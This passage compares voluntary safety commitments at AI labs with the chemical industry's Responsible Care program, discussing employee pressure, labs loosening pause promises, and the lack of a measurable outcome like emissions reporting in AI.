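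AI labs also have many employees who joined because they were worried about the technology, which is probably rare at chemical companies. These employees can put some pressure on a lab to keep its promises by protesting or resigning, and this may partly replace the penalties that Responsible Care lacked. The pressure has had limits so far, since all four labs that promised to pause under some conditions later loosened those promises.

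Outcomes are also much harder to measure in AI. American law required chemical plants to report their emissions every year, which gave King and Lenox a measure of conduct separate from the companies' pledges. They chose emissions over accidents partly because accidents were too rare to be a good measure of a company's performance. In AI, rare accidents are the main concern, and no lab has to publish a yearly figure comparable to a chemical plant's emissions.
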